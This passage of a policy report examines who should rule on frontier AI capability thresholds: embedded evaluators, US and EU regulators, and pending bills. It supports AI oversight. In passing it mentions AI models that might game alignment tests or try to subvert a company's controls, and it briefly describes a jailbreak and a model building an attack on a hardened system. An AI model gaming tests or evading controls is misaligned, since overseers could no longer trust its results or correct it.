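| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | The first phase covers only that run |
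| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Many safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily invited credible evaluators. But he noticed that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge and instead presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies had pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

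All four assessments at OpenAI concern alignment, safeguards or monitoring, and none tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

### The five conditions in the open letter

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. It sets out five minimum conditions for a credible embedded evaluation:

1. The evaluator is independent. AI companies don't own or govern it, have no other significant business with it, and don't make any payment depend on its findings. It has full editorial control, and it discloses and mitigates conflicts of interest.
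2. Each company embeds several evaluators with different expertise. They may say publicly where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. They can speak to the company's board without going through management. The company can redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
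4. The company cannot retaliate over an unflattering conclusion. Evaluators have reasonable protection from lawsuits and can count on keeping their funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including to systems, data, offices and private conversations with staff. The exceptions protect data belonging to customers and other third parties.

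Some of the signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, so they would benefit from secure funding and better access. But the conditions also impose duties on evaluators, and the second condition invites competition.

The second condition would have helped with Anthropic's research threshold. A second team might have reached a different conclusion from METR's, and readers would have learned how much the conclusion depended on judgment.

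The letter recommends turning such conditions into enforceable standards. It cites AEF-1, the forum's own standard for evaluators' working terms, and its early use by METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions it worked under at OpenAI, which should make evaluations easier to compare but doesn't remove any restrictions. Transluce's agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI ruled that it had reached the Critical threshold, so an evaluator bound by similar terms could not have published results disputing the ruling.

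### What METR may say about redactions

METR's terms have changed over the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote its public report.

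In October METR published its general approach to transparency, which includes the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR used this right at Anthropic. Without it, a company could mislead readers by removing the strongest evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, which would make the evaluator look careless.

But the right has limits. METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Anthropic's right to redact "any non-public information" is also much broader than the critical interests listed in the open letter, because it can cover a fact just because the company has never published it.

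Under Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so publicly.

Requiring attestation is defensible because an employee may be mistaken or may be describing somebody else's project. But employees are most useful to an evaluator when they reveal something management has not written down. If an employee mentions a worrying test that OpenAI abandoned, Apollo would have to find the records or ask the company to confirm it.

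### How much assurance an audit can give

Even when an evaluator works under good terms, readers need to know how far it relied on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies.

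In January 2026, nobody was doing better than Level 1. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of risks across the whole company. Depending on the level, the evidence may include a model's internals, its training process, the company's allocation of computing power, records of the company's decisions, and interviews with staff.

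At level 3, auditors take still less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and processes. At level 4, they can rule out any significant deception by the company. When Brundage and colleagues wrote, nobody could yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4. They recommended level 1 as a starting point for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

METR's autumn assessment at Anthropic had several features of level 2, since it combined interviews with internal data. But METR depended on Anthropic to supply the data, just as Duke depended on GSK for the RECORD files. Any adjudicator appointed soon would also depend on the company it was assessing for data.

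Brundage and colleagues made two other recommendations that would suit threshold rulings. Auditors should choose their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's, and their findings should lapse when an important assumption no longer holds. For example, if an auditor found that a model couldn't complete a certain kind of attack, that finding would lapse once the company gave the model much better software tools, even if the model itself had not changed.

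### The objection that access is not evidence

The think tank Brookings questioned how much this access would achieve and asked how to ensure that the results would be useful (*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, 2026). According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered alongside access.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why evidence may be lacking even when access is good. Cotra supports having outsiders verify companies' safety commitments, but thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies seldom make structured safety claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests,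 but training may have taught the models to game the tests.

To address the first of these problems, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. One claim at OpenAI is that its models have not tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but finding none would be much weaker evidence that it is true, because the monitoring might have missed some attempts.

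*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, argues that access inside a company is valuable because many risks depend on how the company uses and governs its models internally, which an evaluator cannot learn by testing a public product. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate concerns.

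Many of these judgments require access, but access doesn't provide a method for making them. METR needed to be inside Anthropic to estimate the pace of unreleased progress, yet reasonable ways of analysing the data gave very different answers. This makes it more important to agree on the measures for a threshold ruling before the evaluator arrives.

Cotra's remedy, publishing the evidence, also conflicts with the main justification for embedding evaluators. Anthropic argues that some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it shows this information to evaluators and lets them publish their reasoned conclusions. Cotra worries that the field can't develop standards if everyone has to trust opaque judgments. RECORD suggests a partial compromise, since Duke published its methods and counts but not patients' files. AI evaluators could often publish their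 test designs and scores, though Anthropic's redactions show that a company may consider even measures of its progress too sensitive to release.

### How the terms compare with clinical independence

Clinical researchers agreed in 2022 on a definition of independence for adjudicators. The open letter's conditions for evaluators are looser than that definition in some places and broader in others.

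| Point | Clinical definition | Open letter | AI evaluators by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Any financial benefit that could affect objectivity, or look as if it does | No payment that depends on the findings | Anthropic pays Accenture; Transluce takes no payment but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
| Other ties | Even an unpaid advisory role can disqualify | No ownership, control or other significant business | Apollo Research has done joint research with OpenAI |
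| Role in the work under review | No primary role in designing, running or analysing the trial | No specific rule | Goodfire will help OpenAI monitor and debug training |
| Appearances | A conflict counts if others could think it affects objectivity | Disclose and mitigate potential conflicts | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Choice of people | No ties to the sponsor or the trial's organisers | No specific rule | OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member |

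Accenture's other interests are harder to excuse than payment alone. It helps businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits when they trust AI, and it is making a large investment alongside the company it evaluates. Sponsors also pay for clinical events committees, and the clinical definition makes an exception for a member's work on the committee.

Goodfire would be even harder to accept as an adjudicator. It will help OpenAI improve the same training it examines, which Mowshowitz thought looked a lot like contract work. He also relays The Information's report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may still give OpenAI excellent advice, but its position resembles that of a physician who helped run a trial, and the 2022 definition would not let that physician judge the trial's heart attacks.

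The letter adds protection after the evaluator has started work, which the clinical definition's list of roles and ties doesn't provide. An organisation can have no conflicts on its first day and become cautious later because one company controls its access and funding. Brundage and colleagues would go further, with standard contracts to stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor, and a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

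### Why an evaluator is not yet an adjudicator

An evaluator reports its findings and the company decides what to do about them, whereas an adjudicator's answer is the official result. In the PURSUIT drug trial, the adjudication committee's count made the drug look less effective, but it still determined the trial's main result. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the research threshold, but Anthropic's ruling that they had not still stood.

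When Anthropic announced the Accenture agreement, it said that "the safety of our models remains our responsibility". That is sensible, since a company should not be able to blame its evaluator for an accident. But Anthropic could remain responsible for a model without having the final say on whether it had crossed a threshold, just as a drug company remains responsible for its drug after an independent committee has classified the outcomes.

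Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can give the bank orders, whereas METR and Transluce are nonprofits that the companies invited in. OpenAI's arrangement comes closest to giving an evaluator a way to change a decision. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete findings and can review management's decisions, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance.

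Legislation could make it harder for companies to withdraw evaluators' access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on advanced AI. Illinois has passed a law that will require large developers to commission independent compliance audits from 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). However, an audit can confirm that a company followed its rules without re-examining the company's ruling on a threshold.

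Turning an evaluator into an adjudicator would require a different agreement. The evaluator and the developer would have to settle the exact question beforehand, and the developer would have to commit to applying the stricter safeguards if the ruling went against it. METR could call a crossing "plausible" and explain its doubts, but an adjudicator would have to answer yes or no by a deadline.

Giving embedded evaluators the power to rule on capability thresholds could make them worse at their present job. Employees might be less candid with someone whose report could stop a launch, and companies would have more reason to contest requests for data. Evaluators who have worked beside a company's staff for months might also find it harder to rule against the company.

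Clinical trials avoid some of this because monitors check hospitals' records and separate physicians make the rulings. Embedded evaluators resemble the monitors more than the physicians. They could collect evidence inside an AI company and pass it to a separate panel, provided the panel received it unredacted.

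## Governments as judge: the United States and the European Union in 2026

METR, Accenture and Transluce could work inside AI companies only because the companies agreed to it. A government can demand evidence and order a company to withdraw a model without the company's consent, so it is an obvious candidate to make rulings that bind the developer. In June 2026 the US government used this kind of power against Anthropic, but it never publicly ruled on what Anthropic's models could do.

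### Eighteen days without Claude Fable 5

Government testing of new models was voluntary in the United States. In an executive order, President Trump asked for access to models before their release but did not require a review (Quartz, 2026). But Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Dario Amodei was calling for mandatory tests covering hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let governments block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

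Two days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to a technology. It restricted access to the newly released Claude Fable 5 and another model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls.

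Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, but said officials had described the evidence only verbally. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak, and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one with the same level of ability.

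Before the release, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic aimed to make broad jailbreaks very difficult to find and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. It had never promised to stop every narrow jailbreak, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every leading developer from releasing new models.

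The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Xinhua reported in *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5, according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But the administration did not explain its decision or describe any changes that had made the model safe, as Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way complained in *Check Before Launch* (2026).

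### A recall without a ruling on capability

The government appears to have made no finding that either model had crossed a capability threshold. It reportedly objected that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards, which is a different question from what the model could do without them. Lutnick's announcement that the government had approved the model implies that the model had met some standard, but nobody outside knows what it was.

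Another problem was that the order did not come out of a systematic evaluation. Parts of the government had already tested the model's safeguards, but Sexton writes that another company found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had played no part in those tests. According to the headline of a Wall Street Journal report he cites, talks between Amazon's chief executive and US officials triggered the crackdown.

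In June 2026 the government acted on a weakness in one developer's model, Fable 5, although Anthropic said that every developer's safeguards had weaknesses of this kind. A fairer procedure would have tried the technique that exposed the weakness on GPT-5.5 and other comparable models before deciding whether Fable 5 was unusually dangerous. The rereading in the CodeBreaK 200 drug trial had a similar flaw, because it covered only patients on the competing drug.

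Sexton asked whether the administration would have treated OpenAI the same way, given that Anthropic's relationship with the Department of War had broken down. Nobody has shown that hostility to Anthropic influenced the order. But the government had published no test and no reasons, so it had little evidence to offer people who suspected that hostility had played a part.

Most of what the public knows about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an incentive to call it minor. Officials may have had classified information that they could not share with the company. Access to such information helps a government adjudicator, especially in rulings on nuclear weapons or attacks by other states, but it also makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find. An 18-day suspension is consistent with either a false alarm or a real problem that Anthropic quietly fixed.

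### The government's own testers

The US government has specialists who could help make a ruling. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models that developers choose to submit, including GPT-5.3-Codex before its release.

CAISI's budget is $15 million. Sexton thinks that is too little to assess models reliably and wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in evaluation, about 13 times CAISI's budget.

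Britain's AI Security Institute has attracted staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by approaching candidates directly, hiring quickly and paying far more than most government jobs. But it has no regulations to enforce, and CAISI can't order a company to withdraw a model. In both countries, the people who know how to test a model lack the power to block it. Those who had that power in the Fable 5 case seem to have acted without a new round of tests.

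### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The main AI bill before Congress is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking site, lists three sponsors from each party and shows referral to committee as the last action.

The bill would make the largest developers hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed to assess them. The requirement would cover developers that, over the previous three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show their independence from the AI industry and submit an adequate plan for their assessments. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if, for example, the organization lost its independence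 or its methods became obsolete.

Several of the bill's rules would have helped in the disputes over RECORD and over Anthropic's research threshold:

- The evaluator could see unredacted records and question staff, and would have to report any important limits on its access.
- The Under Secretary could order another assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, much as the FDA ordered a second reading of RECORD.
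- Developers and evaluators would have to keep the unredacted reports and supporting evidence for at least five years.
- If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original.
- An evaluator that found its earlier conclusion no longer valid would have seven days to report this.

But the bill would leave rulings on capability thresholds with the developers. Each large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it sets its thresholds, how it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and how it uses a third party to assess the risk of crossing a threshold. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The licensed evaluator would instead judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh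 its catastrophic risk.

Whether a model's benefits outweigh its danger is a much harder question to answer consistently. Physicians in the PURSUIT trial of eptifibatide had to decide whether a patient had had a heart attack, but they were not asked whether the drug was worth taking. Similarly, a hacking expert may be able to judge well what a model can do to a hospital's network, but has no special ability to weigh that danger against the model's benefits to medicine or the economy. Sexton makes a related complaint that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

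### How the Secretary could block a model

The power to block a model would belong to the Secretary of Commerce. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order was issued, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could then renew it only by making a new finding.

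According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a developer could request a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. However, the Secretary would also make the final decision on the hearing request, so the first decision from outside the department might come from the court.

The definition of an imminent catastrophic risk can be read in two ways. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. An imminent one is a "present or impending catastrophic risk". If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon but nobody is known to be trying, the risk is arguably already present. On that reading, the Secretary could block almost any model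 past a serious threshold, while a narrower reading would require signs of an actual attack. In February, OpenAI and its critics argued over a less important ambiguity.

The bill would have improved the handling of Fable 5 in some ways. Commerce would have had to tell Anthropic what the danger was, set out the conditions for lifting the order, and send Congress a copy within three days. A narrow jailbreak that exposed a few known flaws would also have been hard to present as a threat to more than 50 people. But a provisional order can last 45 days, so the 18-day suspension could have ended before the Secretary had to publish a finding.

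The bill would make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict an advanced model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration might still try to use export controls by citing a different national security reason, and the June directive gave hardly any reason.

### Anthropic's draft gives the decision to a court

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the company said the bill put its June proposals into legislative language. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the bill with the FRONTIER Act.

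| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates? | A verification organization that the developer hires | Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay |
| Do they need a licence? | Yes, and the Under Secretary can revoke it | No, they register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| What if they find an imminent risk? | They refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours | They report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
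| Who can block the model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| On what proof? | A written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, or a preliminary determination for up to 45 days | The department's own detailed case that the risk is foreseeable and imminent |

Both bills set similar thresholds for harm. Under Anthropic's draft, the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

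A federal judge is better protected from political pressure than a cabinet secretary, and Commerce would probably have struggled to persuade one to block Fable 5 on the evidence Anthropic described. But the draft would also make it hard to act against a model that really was dangerous. The department would have to build its own case even if a competent evaluator had already found an imminent risk, and a judge with no background in AI would then have to assess the technical evidence from scratch. A clinical events committee would likewise be of little use if the people who analysed the trial gave its classifications no weight.

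The lack of a licence for evaluators would weaken their evaluations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, expected evaluators to compete by offering developers the least demanding audits at the lowest price. Developers would also choose and pay their evaluators under the FRONTIER Act, so some of this pressure would remain, but an evaluator that was too lenient could lose its licence. The draft would also prevent Commerce from ever setting standards for evaluators.

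Hashim acknowledged that Anthropic's draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects. It had good security requirements and provisions on automated AI research, a danger missing from the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk. He thought the draft was clearly the work of a company protecting itself after an erratic government had targeted it. That seems plausible. Before the June directive, Anthropic had called for a power to block models, and it still supported one in its statement that day, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The October draft has such a process, but makes the power very hard to use.

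Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company's draft bill did not contain everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that a company would still only circulate terms it could accept. Cimino conceded that the part overriding state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic promised to rewrite it.

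Senators had meanwhile discussed a different approach, in which developers would have a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and the Commerce Secretary could request proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Those talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026).

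### Europe starts with the developer's own assessment

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also designate a model that used less computing power as posing systemic risk.

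In the EU, an outside body rules on a threshold, but mostly based on computing power. Computing power takes much less expertise to measure than hacking ability, but it is a much poorer guide to danger. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules had expected the strictest duties to apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider thresholds based on capability.

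Developers can meet their duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code requires each developer that signs it to write a framework with its own risk tiers, its criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards it would need at each tier. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must:

1. identify the systemic risks the model poses;
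2. analyse each of them;
3. decide whether they are acceptable;
4. if they are not, add safeguards and start again.

The developer makes the decision in step 3 and reports its process to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must also state in its framework whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on the decision to go ahead. It could apparently comply by stating that they have none.

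The Code requires developers to forecast when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they already have, and to give their reasons and assumptions. In Anthropic's case, a dated forecast held by the AI Office would have let an adjudicator compare it with the company's later claims about how fast its research was moving.

### When the Code requires outside evaluators

With two main exceptions, the Code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model's systemic risks, in addition to the developer's own tests.

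The first applies when a new model poses no more of a particular risk than one that has already been through the full process. This saves developers from paying for the same tests for every small update. But the developer makes the comparison, so a developer that underestimates a new model may also wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the outside evaluation that could have corrected the mistake. Anthropic's rule on compulsory reviews has the same weakness.

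The second exception applies if a developer has searched early enough for a qualified evaluator but found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of an adequate search. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it could become a common excuse if the shortage continues. Even when outsiders evaluate the model, their results go into an assessment that the developer completes.

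### From a scientist's warning to a Commission order

The AI Act gives people outside the company a way to challenge that assessment. The Commission appoints a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" setting out the facts and its reasons if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk.

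The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert, but it can respond by demanding documents from the developer. The AI Office can also evaluate the model after consulting a board of representatives from the member states, and the Commission may appoint independent experts for this, including members of the panel. The Commission can request access to the model through its ordinary interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code.

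If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, withdraw the model or recall it. A developer that refuses access or ignores a measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine.

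The basic duties on developers of these models began in August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. These powers would allow something close to an outside ruling, because the Commission could obtain the evidence, commission its own tests and impose a result on the developer. But it would not have to adopt the developer's thresholds, so it could withdraw a model without deciding whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

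Getting from an alert to a recall could take months. The Act itself sets no deadline for the process, and the AI Office may talk to the developer both before it requests access and before the Commission orders a measure. This gives the developer a fair chance to respond, which Anthropic did not have in June, but it would be too slow for a model that was already attacking other companies' computers.

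### Authority without enough expertise

The staffing of these offices may matter as much as their legal powers. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety rules praised the AI Office's technical staff but wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people, within a team of 200 for the whole Act. They also said that, because of constant urgent deadlines, nobody had the job of following developments at the most advanced companies. An office in that position would have trouble judging a claim like Anthropic's about the pace of its own research, which METR could not settle after 11 weeks inside the company.

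The FRONTIER Act may have the same problem. It introduces the Under Secretary in its list of definitions and has no separate section on the office's staff or budget, which is the main criticism in the LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Licensed evaluators could do much of the technical work, but the Under Secretary would still need staff who can tell a good assessment plan from a bad one.

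A technical office could still be ignored even if it had more money. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before blocking a model but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement. The Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment for a final order only if the department had already published methods that applied to the case, so a Secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any.

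Political pressure can also keep a dangerous model available. A government may want its companies to stay ahead of foreign rivals, or may depend on a model for its hacking operations. The FRONTIER Act's requirement to publish final orders wouldn't expose this pressure, because a Secretary who received a warning and did nothing would have no order to publish. The bill could require the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days, even if no order followed.

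Clinical trials handle this by having someone other than the regulator adjudicate. In the RECORD dispute, the FDA left the new rulings to Duke's physicians, then made its own decision about the drug. When the FDA's leaders approved ticagrelor over Marciniak's objections, critics could later examine the disagreement in his written review.

A similar division between emergency orders and rulings on capability would suit AI. The Fable 5 directive took effect within hours, and a government needs to be able to move that fast when a model has escaped its developer's control. An official can reasonably order a short pause with incomplete evidence. Deciding whether the model has crossed a threshold takes longer and requires people who know how to test it. A law could require a technical panel to rule within a fixed period of the official's order, and bar the official from dismissing panel members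 for an unwelcome answer. The official would still decide what to do about the model, but would have to publish the panel's ruling and explain any departure from it.

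## Blinding, voting and burden of proof when there is only one ruling

A panel judging AI systems could copy most of a clinical events committee's procedure, but it would usually make only one ruling per threshold for each model, so no other rulings could offset a mistake.

### How a trial absorbs its committee's mistakes

Suppose that 10% of patients on a placebo and 8% of patients on a new drug really have a heart attack. Suppose also that the trial's committee recognises 90% of real heart attacks (its sensitivity) and correctly rules out a heart attack in 99% of patients who did not have one (its specificity).

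| | Placebo | New drug |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 8% |
| Real heart attacks that the committee counts | 10% × 0.90 = 9.0% | 8% × 0.90 = 7.2% |
| False ones that it adds | 90% × 0.01 = 0.9% | 92% × 0.01 = 0.92% |
| Rate that the trial reports | 9.9% | 8.12% |

The drug's true benefit is 2 percentage points, and the trial's estimate is 1.78. With 5,000 patients in each group, the committee would have misclassified about 181 people, and the result would still correctly show a benefit.

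Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the general formula:

reported difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

Here the multiplier is 1 − 0.01 − 0.10, or 0.89. The formula assumes that the committee makes errors at the same rate in both groups, which is why trials blind their adjudicators. Even with blinding, errors shrink the measured difference between the groups, which makes it harder to tell from chance. In one simulation by Kahan and colleagues, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect under perfect adjudication had only a 40% chance when a single assessor misclassified a fifth of the patients.

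Such errors usually have little effect on the results of real trials, as the pooled comparisons of committees and local doctors showed. For the stroke trial ENOS, *Central masked adjudication of stroke diagnosis at trial entry offered no advantage* simulated 20 times as many errors in diagnosing the type of stroke as the local doctors had made, and the result changed little. However, an error in diagnosis at entry matters less than an error in judging an outcome.

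If the same imaginary committee, with its 90% sensitivity, rules on one AI model that really has crossed a threshold, it has a 10% chance of missing the crossing. If it does, the developer applies none of the stricter safeguards, rather than safeguards that are 11% too weak, as one might infer from the formula.

### Three reviewers, one dossier

One remedy is to have more reviewers. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority vote, each has a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.8%), for a total of 10.4%, about half the error rate of a single reviewer.

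But all three read the same dossier. Suppose the dossier misleads every reviewer into the wrong answer in 10% of cases, and the reviewers err independently in the other 90%. The majority is then wrong 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.104 = 19.4% of the time. The table extends these illustrative figures to larger panels.

| Reviewers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, 10% of dossiers mislead everyone |
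|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 19.4% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 15.2% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 13.0% |

The last column can never fall below 10%, however many reviewers join the panel. Improving the dossiers helps more than adding reviewers. If only 5% of the dossiers were misleading, three reviewers would be wrong 14.9% of the time, slightly less often than five reviewers with the original dossiers. Since few people are qualified to sit on such a panel, a second round of testing is probably a better use of money than a fourth and fifth member.

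Kahan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about trials. They measured assessors' agreement beyond chance on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.9, going from one assessor to three raised the chance of detecting the effect from 39.6% to 39.7%. Agreement is between 0.50 and 0.83 among specialists who read videos of patients' colons for ulcerative colitis trials, and Kahan and colleagues saw little point in using more than three assessors at that level. They also warned that a dominant member can sway a group discussion until the group's conclusion is effectively one person's. Members of a panel ruling on an AI system should therefore write down their conclusions privately before they meet.

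Agreement among colleagues can be especially misleading. By February 2026, Anthropic's models scored too close to the maximum on most of its autonomy tests for the tests to be informative. Its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR. Sixteen people who work for the same company and use the same model with the same tools probably share many blind spots, so their answers are much weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be.

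### When the tests mislead everyone

A dossier based on weak elicitation can mislead a whole panel. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking concerns attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

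OpenAI's experts got further. They gave Astra web access and up to 64 subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel, and let it work for many hours without suggesting ideas. It developed a working attack on a hardened operating system within 12 hours and later broke through the protections of a widely used browser. The two teams chose different targets, so elicitation may not explain the whole gap. But a panel that had seen only Irregular's results could reasonably have ruled that Astra was below Critical, and a unanimous vote would not have made that ruling any safer.

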